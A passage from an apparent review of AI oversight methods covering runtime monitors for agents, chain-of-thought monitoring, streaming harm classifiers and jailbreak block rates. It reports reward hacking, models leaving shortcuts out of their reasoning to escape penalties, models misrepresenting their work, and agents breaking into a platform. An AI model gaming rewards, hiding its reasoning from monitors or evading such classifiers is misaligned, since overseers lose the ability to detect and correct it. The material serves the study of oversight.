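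which gives v ≈ 0.35 and u ≈ 0.07. The chance of staying safe is therefore about 93% in the kitchen and 65% once the robot has left.

ProbGuard intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.9, it would act as soon as the robot left the kitchen. About two thirds of those interventions would be unnecessary, because the robot would have come back in time. With θ = 0.95, it would interrupt the robot whenever the stove was on, and with θ = 0.5, it would not act until the ten minutes were over.

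The intervention can either end the run or add a warning to the model's input so that the model can change its plan. Wang, Wei and colleagues compared the two options on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
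| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but at least 87% of runs ended neither unsafe nor complete. The warning preserved about four fifths of the completed tasks but let through more than five times as many unsafe runs as stopping did. This result supports the argument that redirecting a run is better than discarding it, if the harm is mild enough for a developer to accept a 14% rate of unsafe runs.

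In driving tests, earlier warnings came with more false alarms. ProbGuard monitored Apollo, a self-driving system without a language model, in a simulator. At θ = 0.7, it warned of one collision 38.7 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At θ = 0.5, it raised one on 75% of safe drives. At θ = 0.3, there were no false alarms, but the warnings came between 15.8 seconds and a hundredth of a second before the violation, and a hundredth of a second is too short for a car to respond.

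ProbGuard can calculate the probabilities for each state in advance. A check then took less than 50 milliseconds for the household agent and about 100 milliseconds in driving. ProbGuard also used 12% fewer tokens than AgentSpec because it ended or changed bad runs early.

The estimates are rough because Wang, Wei and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs. For the household tasks, they would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs to be 95% confident that the estimates for every property of this kind were within ten percentage points of the truth. A weaker guarantee for a single property takes 185 to 1,016 runs.

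More runs can't fix a poor choice of states. The prediction uses only the current state, and in the stove example that state is the same after one minute away as after nine. The software would therefore report the same risk both times, although anyone watching the clock would worry more at nine minutes. Adding a question such as "away for more than five minutes?" would help, but every extra question can double the number of states, and each state needs its own data.

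*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes software that keeps updating a model of the agent's behaviour as the agent works, and uses it to recalculate the chance of success and the expected number of steps left. For an agent that repairs programs, a very high expected number of steps would suggest that it is stuck in a loop, and the system could end the run. The paper presents a proof of concept and does not measure violation rates. Developers still have to define the states by hand, and an agent can do damage before the software has learned how that agent tends to behave.

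### How much evidence there is

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviewed 38 studies and found that monitoring agents as they run is the most mature way to enforce rules on them. However, no method in the review was at once reliable, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the rules without making the agent less useful.

The review proposes to measure enforcement by the *safe success rate*, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. A monitor that blocks every action scores zero, as does one that allows every action by an agent that always breaks the rules. Counting blocked actions can mislead, because enforcement can stop most unsafe actions and still leave few tasks finished both safely and correctly. This happened with customer-service agents that kept looking for other unsafe routes. AgentSpec's small loss on harmless household tasks looks much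 better, but those tasks gave the agent little reason to come close to breaking a rule.

The reviewers graded the certainty of nine main claims in the field. They rated two "moderate" and seven "very low", the latter meaning that further studies will probably produce substantially different numbers. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow settings, and the finding about customer-service agents rests on one. When the reviewers repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed and one that had appeared since.

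## The case for reading a model's reasoning without penalising it

A gate can stop the refund agent from paying a customer before the identity check, but the proposed tool call doesn't show why the agent tried. The agent may have written the reason in its *chain of thought*, the text that a *reasoning model* produces before it answers or acts. If the agent writes "the identity check keeps failing, so I'll record it as passed", an overseer who reads this can step in before the agent pays the customer.

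Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that developers should read a model's written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, alongside using other safety methods. They warn that the ability to do this may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The third position develops this into a rule that developers should read the reasoning but never penalise a model for what it contains.

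Reading a model's reasoning can help a great deal in catching misbehaviour. OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* looked for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its training reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task, such as quitting a program's tests early so that they seem to pass. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor given only the agent's actions caught 60% of the cases of reward hacking, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. A weaker model can do the monitoring, as GPT-4o did effectively for the more capable o3-mini in the OpenAI study.

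In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would probably have caught them (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

### How a penalty can remove the evidence

Developers train reasoning models by having them attempt many tasks and reinforcing whatever earns a high reward. A developer with a good monitor may want to lower the reward whenever the reasoning contains a plan to cheat. The model can avoid that penalty by not cheating, but it can also avoid it by continuing to cheat and leaving the plan out of its reasoning.

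Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task passes the tests 60% of the time and a shortcut passes them 90% of the time. A pass earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.5 points. The expected rewards are then:

| What the model does | No penalty | Penalty for mentioning a shortcut | Penalty for taking a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
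| Takes the shortcut silently | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

When the reasoning is penalised for revealing shortcuts, the model gets the most reward by taking a shortcut and not mentioning it. Without that penalty, it gains nothing by leaving the shortcut out. Penalising every shortcut, mentioned or not, would give the result the developer wants, but the developer would have to detect shortcuts without help from the reasoning. Using the reasoning to find bad runs and then lowering the reward for the whole run has the same effect as penalising the reasoning, because unmentioned shortcuts still go unpunished.

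A penalty on reasoning may nevertheless work at first. Training can only reinforce what the model already tries, so if the model rarely takes a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning, the penalty mostly favours honest solutions. Once a few of these silent shortcuts occur, they earn the highest reward and become more common. This would explain why *CoT Monitoring* found that light training against a monitor produced more capable and better-behaved agents. Naru News adds that the agents cheated less often but did not stop, and that their reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating. The developer therefore lost the best means of finding the cheating that remained.

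### The accident in a Gemini training run

Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report on the model. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

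Anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

Google also looked at a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking. It is weaker evidence that the penalty increased the hacking, since models can learn more shortcuts in training without any pressure on their reasoning. The size of the effect in a full production run is unknown.

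Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The case also shows that a company can break such a policy by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists leaks of reasoning into the grading among the known ways to lose this evidence, so developers have to check what their graders can see.

### Reading, halting, hiding and training

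Overseers can read a model's reasoning, stop a run because of it, hide it from users, or train the model on it. The objection is mainly to the last of these.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't change the model, and neither does halting a run. If the shop stops the refund agent because it has written that it will fake an identity check, the agent is just as likely to write down such a plan in its next run. But if the developer later trains the model on the shop's logs and counts halted runs as failures, the halts penalise the reasoning, perhaps without anyone having decided to do so. The developer could avoid this by leaving those runs out of the training data.

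Developers commonly hide a model's raw reasoning from customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers summaries instead of the raw text. Anthropic could return the full text, a summary or nothing, and returned nothing by default for its Fable and Mythos models. A developer that hides the reasoning from customers can still have its own monitor read all of it. Hiding it may even help preserve the reasoning as evidence, because a company that shows raw reasoning to customers has a motive to train it to look presentable. But outsiders can't check the developer's claims about reasoning they can't see, so Davies and Bearman want qualified third parties to have access.

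A developer who never trains on the reasoning may still change it by rewarding the answer because, as *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* points out, the same model writes both. For example, a refund agent trained never to mention a customer's debts in its messages might stop mentioning them in its reasoning while still taking them into account.

### How far overseers can still rely on visible reasoning

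Davies and Bearman describe monitoring a model's reasoning as a chain of five conditions. The model must need written reasoning for complex work, the text must be readable, and it must reflect what the model is computing. The monitor must then catch harmful behaviour, and catch more of it than it would from the actions alone. Not penalising the reasoning mainly helps the text keep reflecting the model's computation, and the other four conditions can still fail.

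The third was never secure. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News. A model may also have no plan to deceive that it could write down. *why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, reports that models often misrepresent their work without any planned deception in the reasoning. In a typical chain of thought, the model just announces a summary of what it has done, and an overseer would have to compare that summary with the model's actions to find the falsehood.

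Two changes during 2026 have made the evidence weaker. Models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and some have gained more control over what they write. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported low control across leading models and described this as reassuring. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

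A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of AISI's figures. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because these tests used explicit instructions, they measure what models can do, not how often a model leaves something out on its own.

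Much of the decline has nothing to do with penalties. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the ability to work without written reasoning to some changes in architecture and to lower *perplexity* in the base model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}))

for a text of N tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lowering this number is the whole purpose of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so developers can hardly avoid this cause while they keep building better models. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond monitoring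 of this kind.

The OpenAI study also finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, but calls its two measures imperfect. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) supports that caution, finding that across 12 models the relationship between control and how well a monitor could predict the model's behaviour depended on the task and the test. Control also hasn't risen steadily. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on control than every model current in October 2026. Nobody had noticed, because the benchmark didn't exist when the model came out.

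*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that a model's need to write out its reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will be open. The paper distinguishes between what steps a model took and why it gave its answer. A model might have to write out a long calculation and still omit the hint that led it to prefer one result.

Developers report the same trend in their own products. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra showed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Google found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. OpenAI released Astra anyway, and Davies and Bearman infer that concern for reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's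 chief scientist co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

A written plan to cheat is still a good reason to stop a run. A chain of thought without such a plan is less reassuring than it was in 2025, particularly on tasks the model could do without writing anything. Penalties also become riskier as models gain more control over their reasoning, because a model can more easily avoid a penalty by leaving things out.

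### The case for shaping the reasoning

One drawback of the rule against training on reasoning, which Davies and Bearman acknowledge, is that models sometimes produce dangerous information in their reasoning. If a chatbot works out how to synthesise a poison and then refuses to share it, anyone who can read its reasoning can still see the instructions. A company that runs the model itself can hide the reasoning or filter what it displays, so it doesn't need to train the model to keep such information out. A company that publishes the model's weights can't do this, because whoever runs the model sees every token. The case for training on the reasoning is much stronger for such models.

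Training that ignores a model's reasoning also misses a possible benefit, because rewarding good steps can improve results. *Outcome supervision* rewards a model for its final result, and *process supervision* rewards individual steps. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI compared the two on mathematics problems in 2022 and 2023. Outcome supervision can reward a correct answer reached through a faulty argument, whereas scoring each step locates the fault. OpenAI argued that process supervision was also good for safety, because it trained models to produce reasoning that people endorsed. Supporters of the third position now worry that such training can teach a model to write reasoning that people endorse while it reaches its answer in some other way.

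Recent work combines the two. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, start from GRPO, a common method of outcome supervision. The agent attempts the same task several times, and attempt i with reward R_i receives the credit

A_i = (R_i − μ) / (σ + δ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every step in the attempt gets the same credit, so a pointless lookup in a successful run counts as much as the step that solved the problem.

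Yang and colleagues multiply the credit for step t by a weight w_t. The weights are all positive, stay within fixed bounds and average 1 over the run. If a successful refund run has a credit of 1, its four steps might receive 0.9, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, where the identity check receives the most. To set the weights, the method extracts advice from successful attempts at the task and measures how much more likely each action becomes when the model has that advice. Even a sensible step cannot receive positive credit if the run fails.

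Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, combining the step signals with GRPO beat GRPO alone by an average of 10.6 points. Training on the step signals alone did badly. On simulated household tasks, one small model completed 28.1% with step signals alone, 74.2% with GRPO and 86.3% with the combination. Training applies the weights to the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, but the weights depend on the actions and not on what the reasoning contains. Someone who holds the third position could accept this method, except for the risk that rewarding actions also changes the reasoning.

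Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, challenge the rule more directly by training on the reasoning in order to make it *more* revealing. They reward reasoning C for being informative about the model's output Y, as measured by the mutual information

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The reward involves no monitor or list of forbidden thoughts, so avoiding particular words doesn't increase it. Bakker and Anwar tried this reward on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the method made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict.

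These results suggest that the rule "never train on the reasoning" is too broad, and that the danger comes from penalising particular content. But a chain of thought can be informative about an action without explaining it. If the refund agent writes "I will now refund €80" and does so, its reasoning predicts the refund perfectly, but the overseer still doesn't know why the agent skipped the identity check.

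## How early harm can be recognised in a response

A model's written reasoning may reveal little, and sometimes there is none, but a monitor can always read the response itself while the model is still writing it. This helps most when harm shows in the first few sentences, because the monitor can stop the response before it reveals much harmful information. If harm shows only near the end, the monitor has to judge the response on little evidence or wait, and an endpoint filter would work just as well.

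### Recognising harm and predicting it

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares how two models respond when asked how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One refuses, and the other begins "Sure! Here is how". That opening contains no harmful information, so a monitor that stops the response there is *predicting* harm, while one that waits for the first working instruction is *recognising* it.

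A monitor can recognise harm only after the model has written some of it, and a user watching the stream may already have read it. Predicting harm can flag a response sooner, but that response might have turned out to be harmless. For example, a reply to a question about getting onto a neighbour's Wi-Fi could begin "Sure! Here is how" and then suggest asking the neighbour for a guest password.

Predictions can also only be so accurate. If 70% of the responses that begin with a certain prefix end up harmful, the best possible score for that prefix is 0.7, and a monitor that stops all of those responses is wrong about three in ten of them.

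Most studies of early detection mix recognising harm already in the text with predicting harm still to come. They label the whole response as harmful or harmless and measure how soon a classifier arrives at that label, so an early answer that matches the label counts as correct even if no harm has appeared yet.

### How a streaming classifier works

A streaming classifier scores the unfinished response after each token or chunk, and the system stops the response when the score crosses a threshold. The easiest way to build one is to take a classifier trained on finished responses and run it on every prefix. *From Judgment to Interference* compared this shortcut with a purpose-built classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM). All the classifiers below started from one of two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models.

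| Classifier | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, reads the finished response | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 1.5B, same training, reads every prefix | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| SCM-1.5B, reads every prefix | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 7B, reads the finished response | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| 7B, same training, reads every prefix | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| SCM-7B, reads every prefix | 2.3% | 2.8% |

Checking partial responses with a classifier trained only on finished ones raised the false alarm rate to between 21% and 37%. Repeated checks give a classifier more chances to err, but SCM also checks at every token and has few false alarms. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the training, which leads the classifier to treat a fragment as a complete response.

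SCM learned from labels on single words as well as on whole responses. The labels come from FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompt-response pairs built for this purpose. A language model identified the harmful sentences, and software then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them. This is crude, since it also marks every ordinary noun in a harmful sentence. The researchers had first tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, and comparing the word choices of a model with and without safety training, but neither gave sensible labels.

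In training, SCM produces a harm score for each token and one for the whole response. It is penalised for errors in both, and also when the two disagree. With c_hol as the score for the response and c_tok as the highest score of any token, the penalty for disagreement is

−log(1 − c_hol + c_hol · c_tok)

If the response scores 0.9 but no token scores above 0.1, the penalty is about 1.7. If a token scores 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.1. This trains the classifier to give a high score to at least one token in any response that it scores as harmful. When SCM is in use, it relies only on the token scores.

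The system stops the response once k tokens have scored above the threshold. A larger k raised the share of stopped responses that were actually harmful from about 84% to 98%, but lowered the share of harmful responses that the system stopped from about 99% to 91%. The paper suggests a small k for a children's service and a larger one for customer support.

SCM-7B stopped half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. On average, it stopped them after 18% of their tokens. Harmful responses in FineHarm average a little over 400 words, so a user would have read about 75 words by then. In some cases, SCM predicted harm before it appeared. For example, one response calls poaching illegal and damaging, then continues "However, for those who are determined". SCM flagged the response at "However", before it gave any instructions.

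The data make early detection fairly easy. About 99% of the harmful responses answer a harmful prompt, and SCM's input includes the prompt. Flagging every response to a harmful prompt would catch nearly all the harmful responses, but also 37% of the harmless ones. SCM does much better than that, so it must be using the response too. But many of the harmless responses to harmful prompts are presumably refusals, which can usually be recognised from the first sentence.

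### Stopping before the harm begins

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, compared when three monitors stepped in with when the harm began. They chose 300 responses in which the unsafe passages were easy to locate. People marked the unsafe tokens, and the first marked token counted as the onset of harm.

SCM and Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream, both classifiers trained on token labels, tended to stop well before the onset of harm. Fang and colleagues think this training makes classifiers react to isolated keywords.

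Their own monitor, NExT-Guard, needs no token labels. It builds on a classifier for finished responses, and on a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into many separate features, of which only a few are active at a time. It works as follows:

1. Run safe and unsafe examples through the classifier and record how strongly each feature responds.
2. Give each feature j the score s_j = (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) / (σ_unsafe + σ_safe), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its activation in each group. A high score means that the feature responds reliably to unsafe text.
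3. Keep the highest-scoring features, typically 32.
4. At each new token, add up the activations of these features, weighted by their scores, and stop the response if the sum exceeds a threshold.

Across all 300 responses, the distribution of NExT-Guard's stopping points closely matched the distribution of points where humans marked the start of harm. The two may not match within each response, since stops that came too early in some responses could offset late ones in others.

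It is also unclear whether stopping before the onset is a fault. These responses later became unsafe, so an early stop may have been a correct prediction that spared the user the harmful part. It is a fault if the same trigger also stops harmless responses, but this test didn't measure whether it does.

The evidence that earlier monitors often act before any harm appears is stronger than the evidence that this is a mistake. On three ordinary response benchmarks, NExT-Guard had an average F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, of 84.3, against 77.0 for the best other streaming classifier. But the whole advantage comes from one benchmark, where it scored 88.8 against 63.7. On the other two, that classifier scored slightly higher on average.

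### How much text a classifier needs

Mishra and colleagues tested how well classifiers trained on finished responses can rank unfinished ones. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, producing 41,944 prompt-response pairs. A language model judged whether each response complied with a malicious request. Two people checked 1,050 of the pairs, and each agreed with the judge on at least 92% of them.

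The prompts' labels from their original datasets matched the labels on the responses 50.46% of the time, because 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful.

The figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because only about 520 of the nearly 3,200 "malicious" prompts come from a collection of harmful requests. The others come from collections of *prompt injections*, which are texts written to override a model's instructions and need not contain a dangerous request.

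A better reason to read the response is that the models differed in which prompts they answered harmfully, so a developer can't tell from a label on the prompt which model will comply. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, 159 did so from exactly one and only 18 from all seven.

The researchers trained five classifiers on finished responses, then tested them on only the beginnings. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, averaged over all levels of strictness. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing here scores about 0.04.

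After reading 30% of a response, the five classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their AUPRC on the full response. Four of them made most of their improvement over the prompt alone within the first 10%. The best classifier, a retrained Llama Guard 3, had an AUPRC of 0.05 on the prompt alone, about 0.78 after 30% of the response and 0.885 on the full response.

Even on the full text, this classifier made mistakes. The test set had 6,998 pairs, about 249 of them harmful. At the chosen threshold, the classifier caught about 218 of the harmful pairs and wrongly flagged about 73 harmless responses, so about a quarter of its flags were false alarms.

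These results can't show that a monitor can safely decide after a third of the response, mainly because the sample contains so few harmful responses and most of them answer overt requests. A model that complies with an overt request usually makes this obvious in its opening line. If 20 of the 249 harmful test responses had turned harmful only in their second half, a classifier that missed all 20 at the 30% mark would have a detection rate just eight percentage points lower, so its failure on this kind of harm would barely show in the average.

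A researcher also needs the finished response to find the 30% mark. A monitor at token 150 can't determine whether the response will end at token 200 or token 2,000.

Mishra and colleagues never ran a monitor that stops responses, so they have no figures for how much harmful text would have reached users or how many harmless responses the monitor would have cut off. All the prompts are single questions, so the data don't cover harm that builds up over a conversation. The models have at most 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

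### Anthropic's classifiers

The best-documented streaming classifiers for a commercial chatbot come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation, which was meant to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Language models generated the training examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content that are allowed and forbidden. One classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the response.

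After every token, the response classifier estimated whether the *full* response would be harmful. Training compared each estimate with the label of the full response. Later in training, this comparison increasingly used the highest estimate so far, because a system can't undo its decision to stop a response.

An early prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. In an automated test, the improved version blocked more than 95% of attempts to get around the model's safety training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

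Blocking a response doesn't help much if the dangerous part has already reached the user. Sharma and colleagues checked for this in 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. When the response classifier had blocked a response, they cut it at the token that triggered the block and asked a language model whether the text up to that point was already harmful. The model judged it harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts.

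The 1.17% is small, but the system's other failures were rare too. It left about 330 responses unblocked, some of which may have been harmless, so late stops may account for a quarter or more of the cases in which harmful text got through. The 1.17% also depends on how much a fragment has to reveal before the judging model classifies it as harmful.

The test assumes that the stream stops at the flagged token. During a trial with outside testers, an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after a flag. For a while, one tester therefore appeared to have defeated the classifiers themselves.

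*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the earlier pair of classifiers. The first change was to use an *exchange classifier*, which judges the response together with the prompt. A list of quantities and temperatures may be harmless after a question about baking and dangerous after a different question, and a classifier that sees only the list can't distinguish the two cases. The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair.

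To reduce computation, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts a lightweight classifier in front of the more compute-intensive one. The lightweight classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones on, which the paper compares to escalating a request to a manager. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because a flag leads only to a second look.

In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*. It computes a weighted sum of activations that the chatbot already produces as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 380,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe and the separate classifier also make different mistakes, so the second stage combines their scores.

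The probe's training departs from the 2025 method on exactly the question of recognising or predicting. Suppose that two training responses share a harmless opening, and one of them later turns harmful. If training compares every prefix with the label of the full response, the best score for the shared opening is 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at token t by

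w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

where z_t is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, averaged over 16 tokens, τ is a constant that they set to 1, and the sum runs over all the scored positions s in the response. A token with a score of −4 then counts about 3,000 times less than one with a score of +4. The probe can call the opening harmless at almost no penalty, as long as it reacts once the harm appears. In a harmless response, one confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, which is appropriate, since one false alarm is enough to cut the response off.

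| System | Computing cost, relative to first row | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last row comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges on for further checking, and the system would have refused about 0.05% of all exchanges. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system, which refused 0.38% in 2025. The newer version of the old design, in the first row, refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

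The cost saving is beyond doubt, but the gain in security is less certain. The rate of 0.005 per thousand in the last row rests on a single weakness found in 198,000 attempts. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 0.028 per thousand, which is above the rate measured for the old design. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between systems.

### Checking claim by claim

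A monitor that checks a response after every token often has to judge incomplete sentences. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks one *claim* at a time. A claim is a stretch of text of some minimum length that ends where the model is likely to write a full stop or start a new line. After each claim, a safety classifier scores the response so far. If the score for "safe" doesn't exceed the score for the most likely harmful category by a set margin, the system deletes the latest claim and the model writes another. Replacing claims changes the response rather than ending it, which has its own side effects.

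Because the system keeps its computations for the claims that have passed, rejecting a claim wastes only the work done on that claim. In Kang and colleagues' tests, this method took less than 5 seconds per response. Generating ten full responses and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds, and the result was less safe by the classifier's scores.

Rewriting a claim during generation makes sense only if nothing later in the response could make it acceptable. In a lesson on phishing, for example, the system may delete the sample email before generating the explanation that would justify including it.

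C-SafeGen also comes with a certificate, a statistical upper limit on risk. The developer runs the system on N test prompts and averages the classifier's risk scores, where the risk of a response is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to "safe". Call this average R̂, and choose a small probability δ of being wrong. The limit r is then the number above R̂ that solves

exp(−N · h(R̂, r)) = δ, with h(a, b) = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

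With an average risk of 2% on 1,000 prompts and δ = 5%, the limit is about 3.3%. With 100 prompts, it is about 7.5%. A second inequality sometimes gives a slightly lower limit, which the method then uses instead.

The proof bounds only the average risk across responses, although the theorem is worded as if it covered each one. An average risk of 3% could mean that every response carries a small risk, or that three in a hundred are certainly harmful and the rest are fine. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test, so a new kind of misuse can invalidate it.

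Most importantly, the classifier's judgments determine the measured risk. If the classifier confidently mistakes a dangerous answer for a safe one, that answer adds almost nothing to the average risk, and the certificate looks just as good. A developer can use the certificate to show that the system meets the classifier's standard on familiar traffic, but needs separate evidence that the standard is right.

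### Holding text back or flagging it later

Companies that rent out language models leave part of this decision to their customers. By default, Amazon's service scans each chunk before sending it, and the company describes this as more accurate than scanning in the background.

Microsoft offers a similar choice. The default holds text back and releases it in chunks, according to *content streaming*, a page of its documentation. The alternative, the asynchronous filter, adds no delay, but its warning can come up to about 1,000 characters late.

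That is about 170 words of English, more than twice as many as SCM needed on average to recognise a harmful response. With such a lag, a better classifier would do little to reduce how much harmful text users see. The application's developer also has to decide what to do with text already on the screen when the warning arrives.

Users can see part of a response that fails even when the system holds text back. Microsoft explains that a streamed response continues until the filter detects forbidden content, so the user keeps the earlier segments. If the application requests the complete response instead, a failed response normally comes back empty, although a long one may occasionally come back in part.

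Microsoft's filter also lets requests through unfiltered when it is down or takes too long. The only sign is an error message in the data that accompanies the response, so a developer who relies on the filter has to check for that message and decide whether to show the text anyway.

Using the asynchronous filter can also have legal consequences. Microsoft promises to protect customers against some copyright claims over its models' output. Under its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, customers who use the asynchronous filter lose this protection for any code that the filter later identifies as protected, unless they comply with the licence the filter cites.

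## What stepwise constraints do to the rest of the output

A streaming classifier that ends a response doesn't change the text before the stop. Other path constraints block a token, and the model must pick another and continue from it. The result may obey the rule and still be worse than the acceptable answers the model sometimes gives without the constraint. How much worse depends on how the constraint steers the choice of replacement.

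### What the model would have written

Let p(x) be the probability that a model produces the complete output x when nothing interferes. Now drop all unacceptable outputs and keep the others in their original proportions. Each acceptable output then has probability

p(x | acceptable) = p(x) / Z

where Z, the *acceptance probability*, is the chance that an ordinary output is acceptable. If the model writes one acceptable answer twice as often as another, it still does so under this distribution.

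This is a natural target because it changes the model as little as possible under a common measure, the *KL divergence*, which is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over the outputs of the altered system q. Any system that produces only acceptable outputs has a divergence of at least −ln Z from the original model, and only the target distribution achieves this minimum.

An endpoint filter can sample exactly from the target distribution by rejection sampling, which means redrawing until an output passes. It discards failed attempts completely, so the outputs that pass keep their original proportions. The drawback is that this can take many attempts. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the average as 1/Z, where Z is the probability that an output passes. That is 1.25 attempts if 80% of outputs are acceptable,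 and a million if one in a million is.

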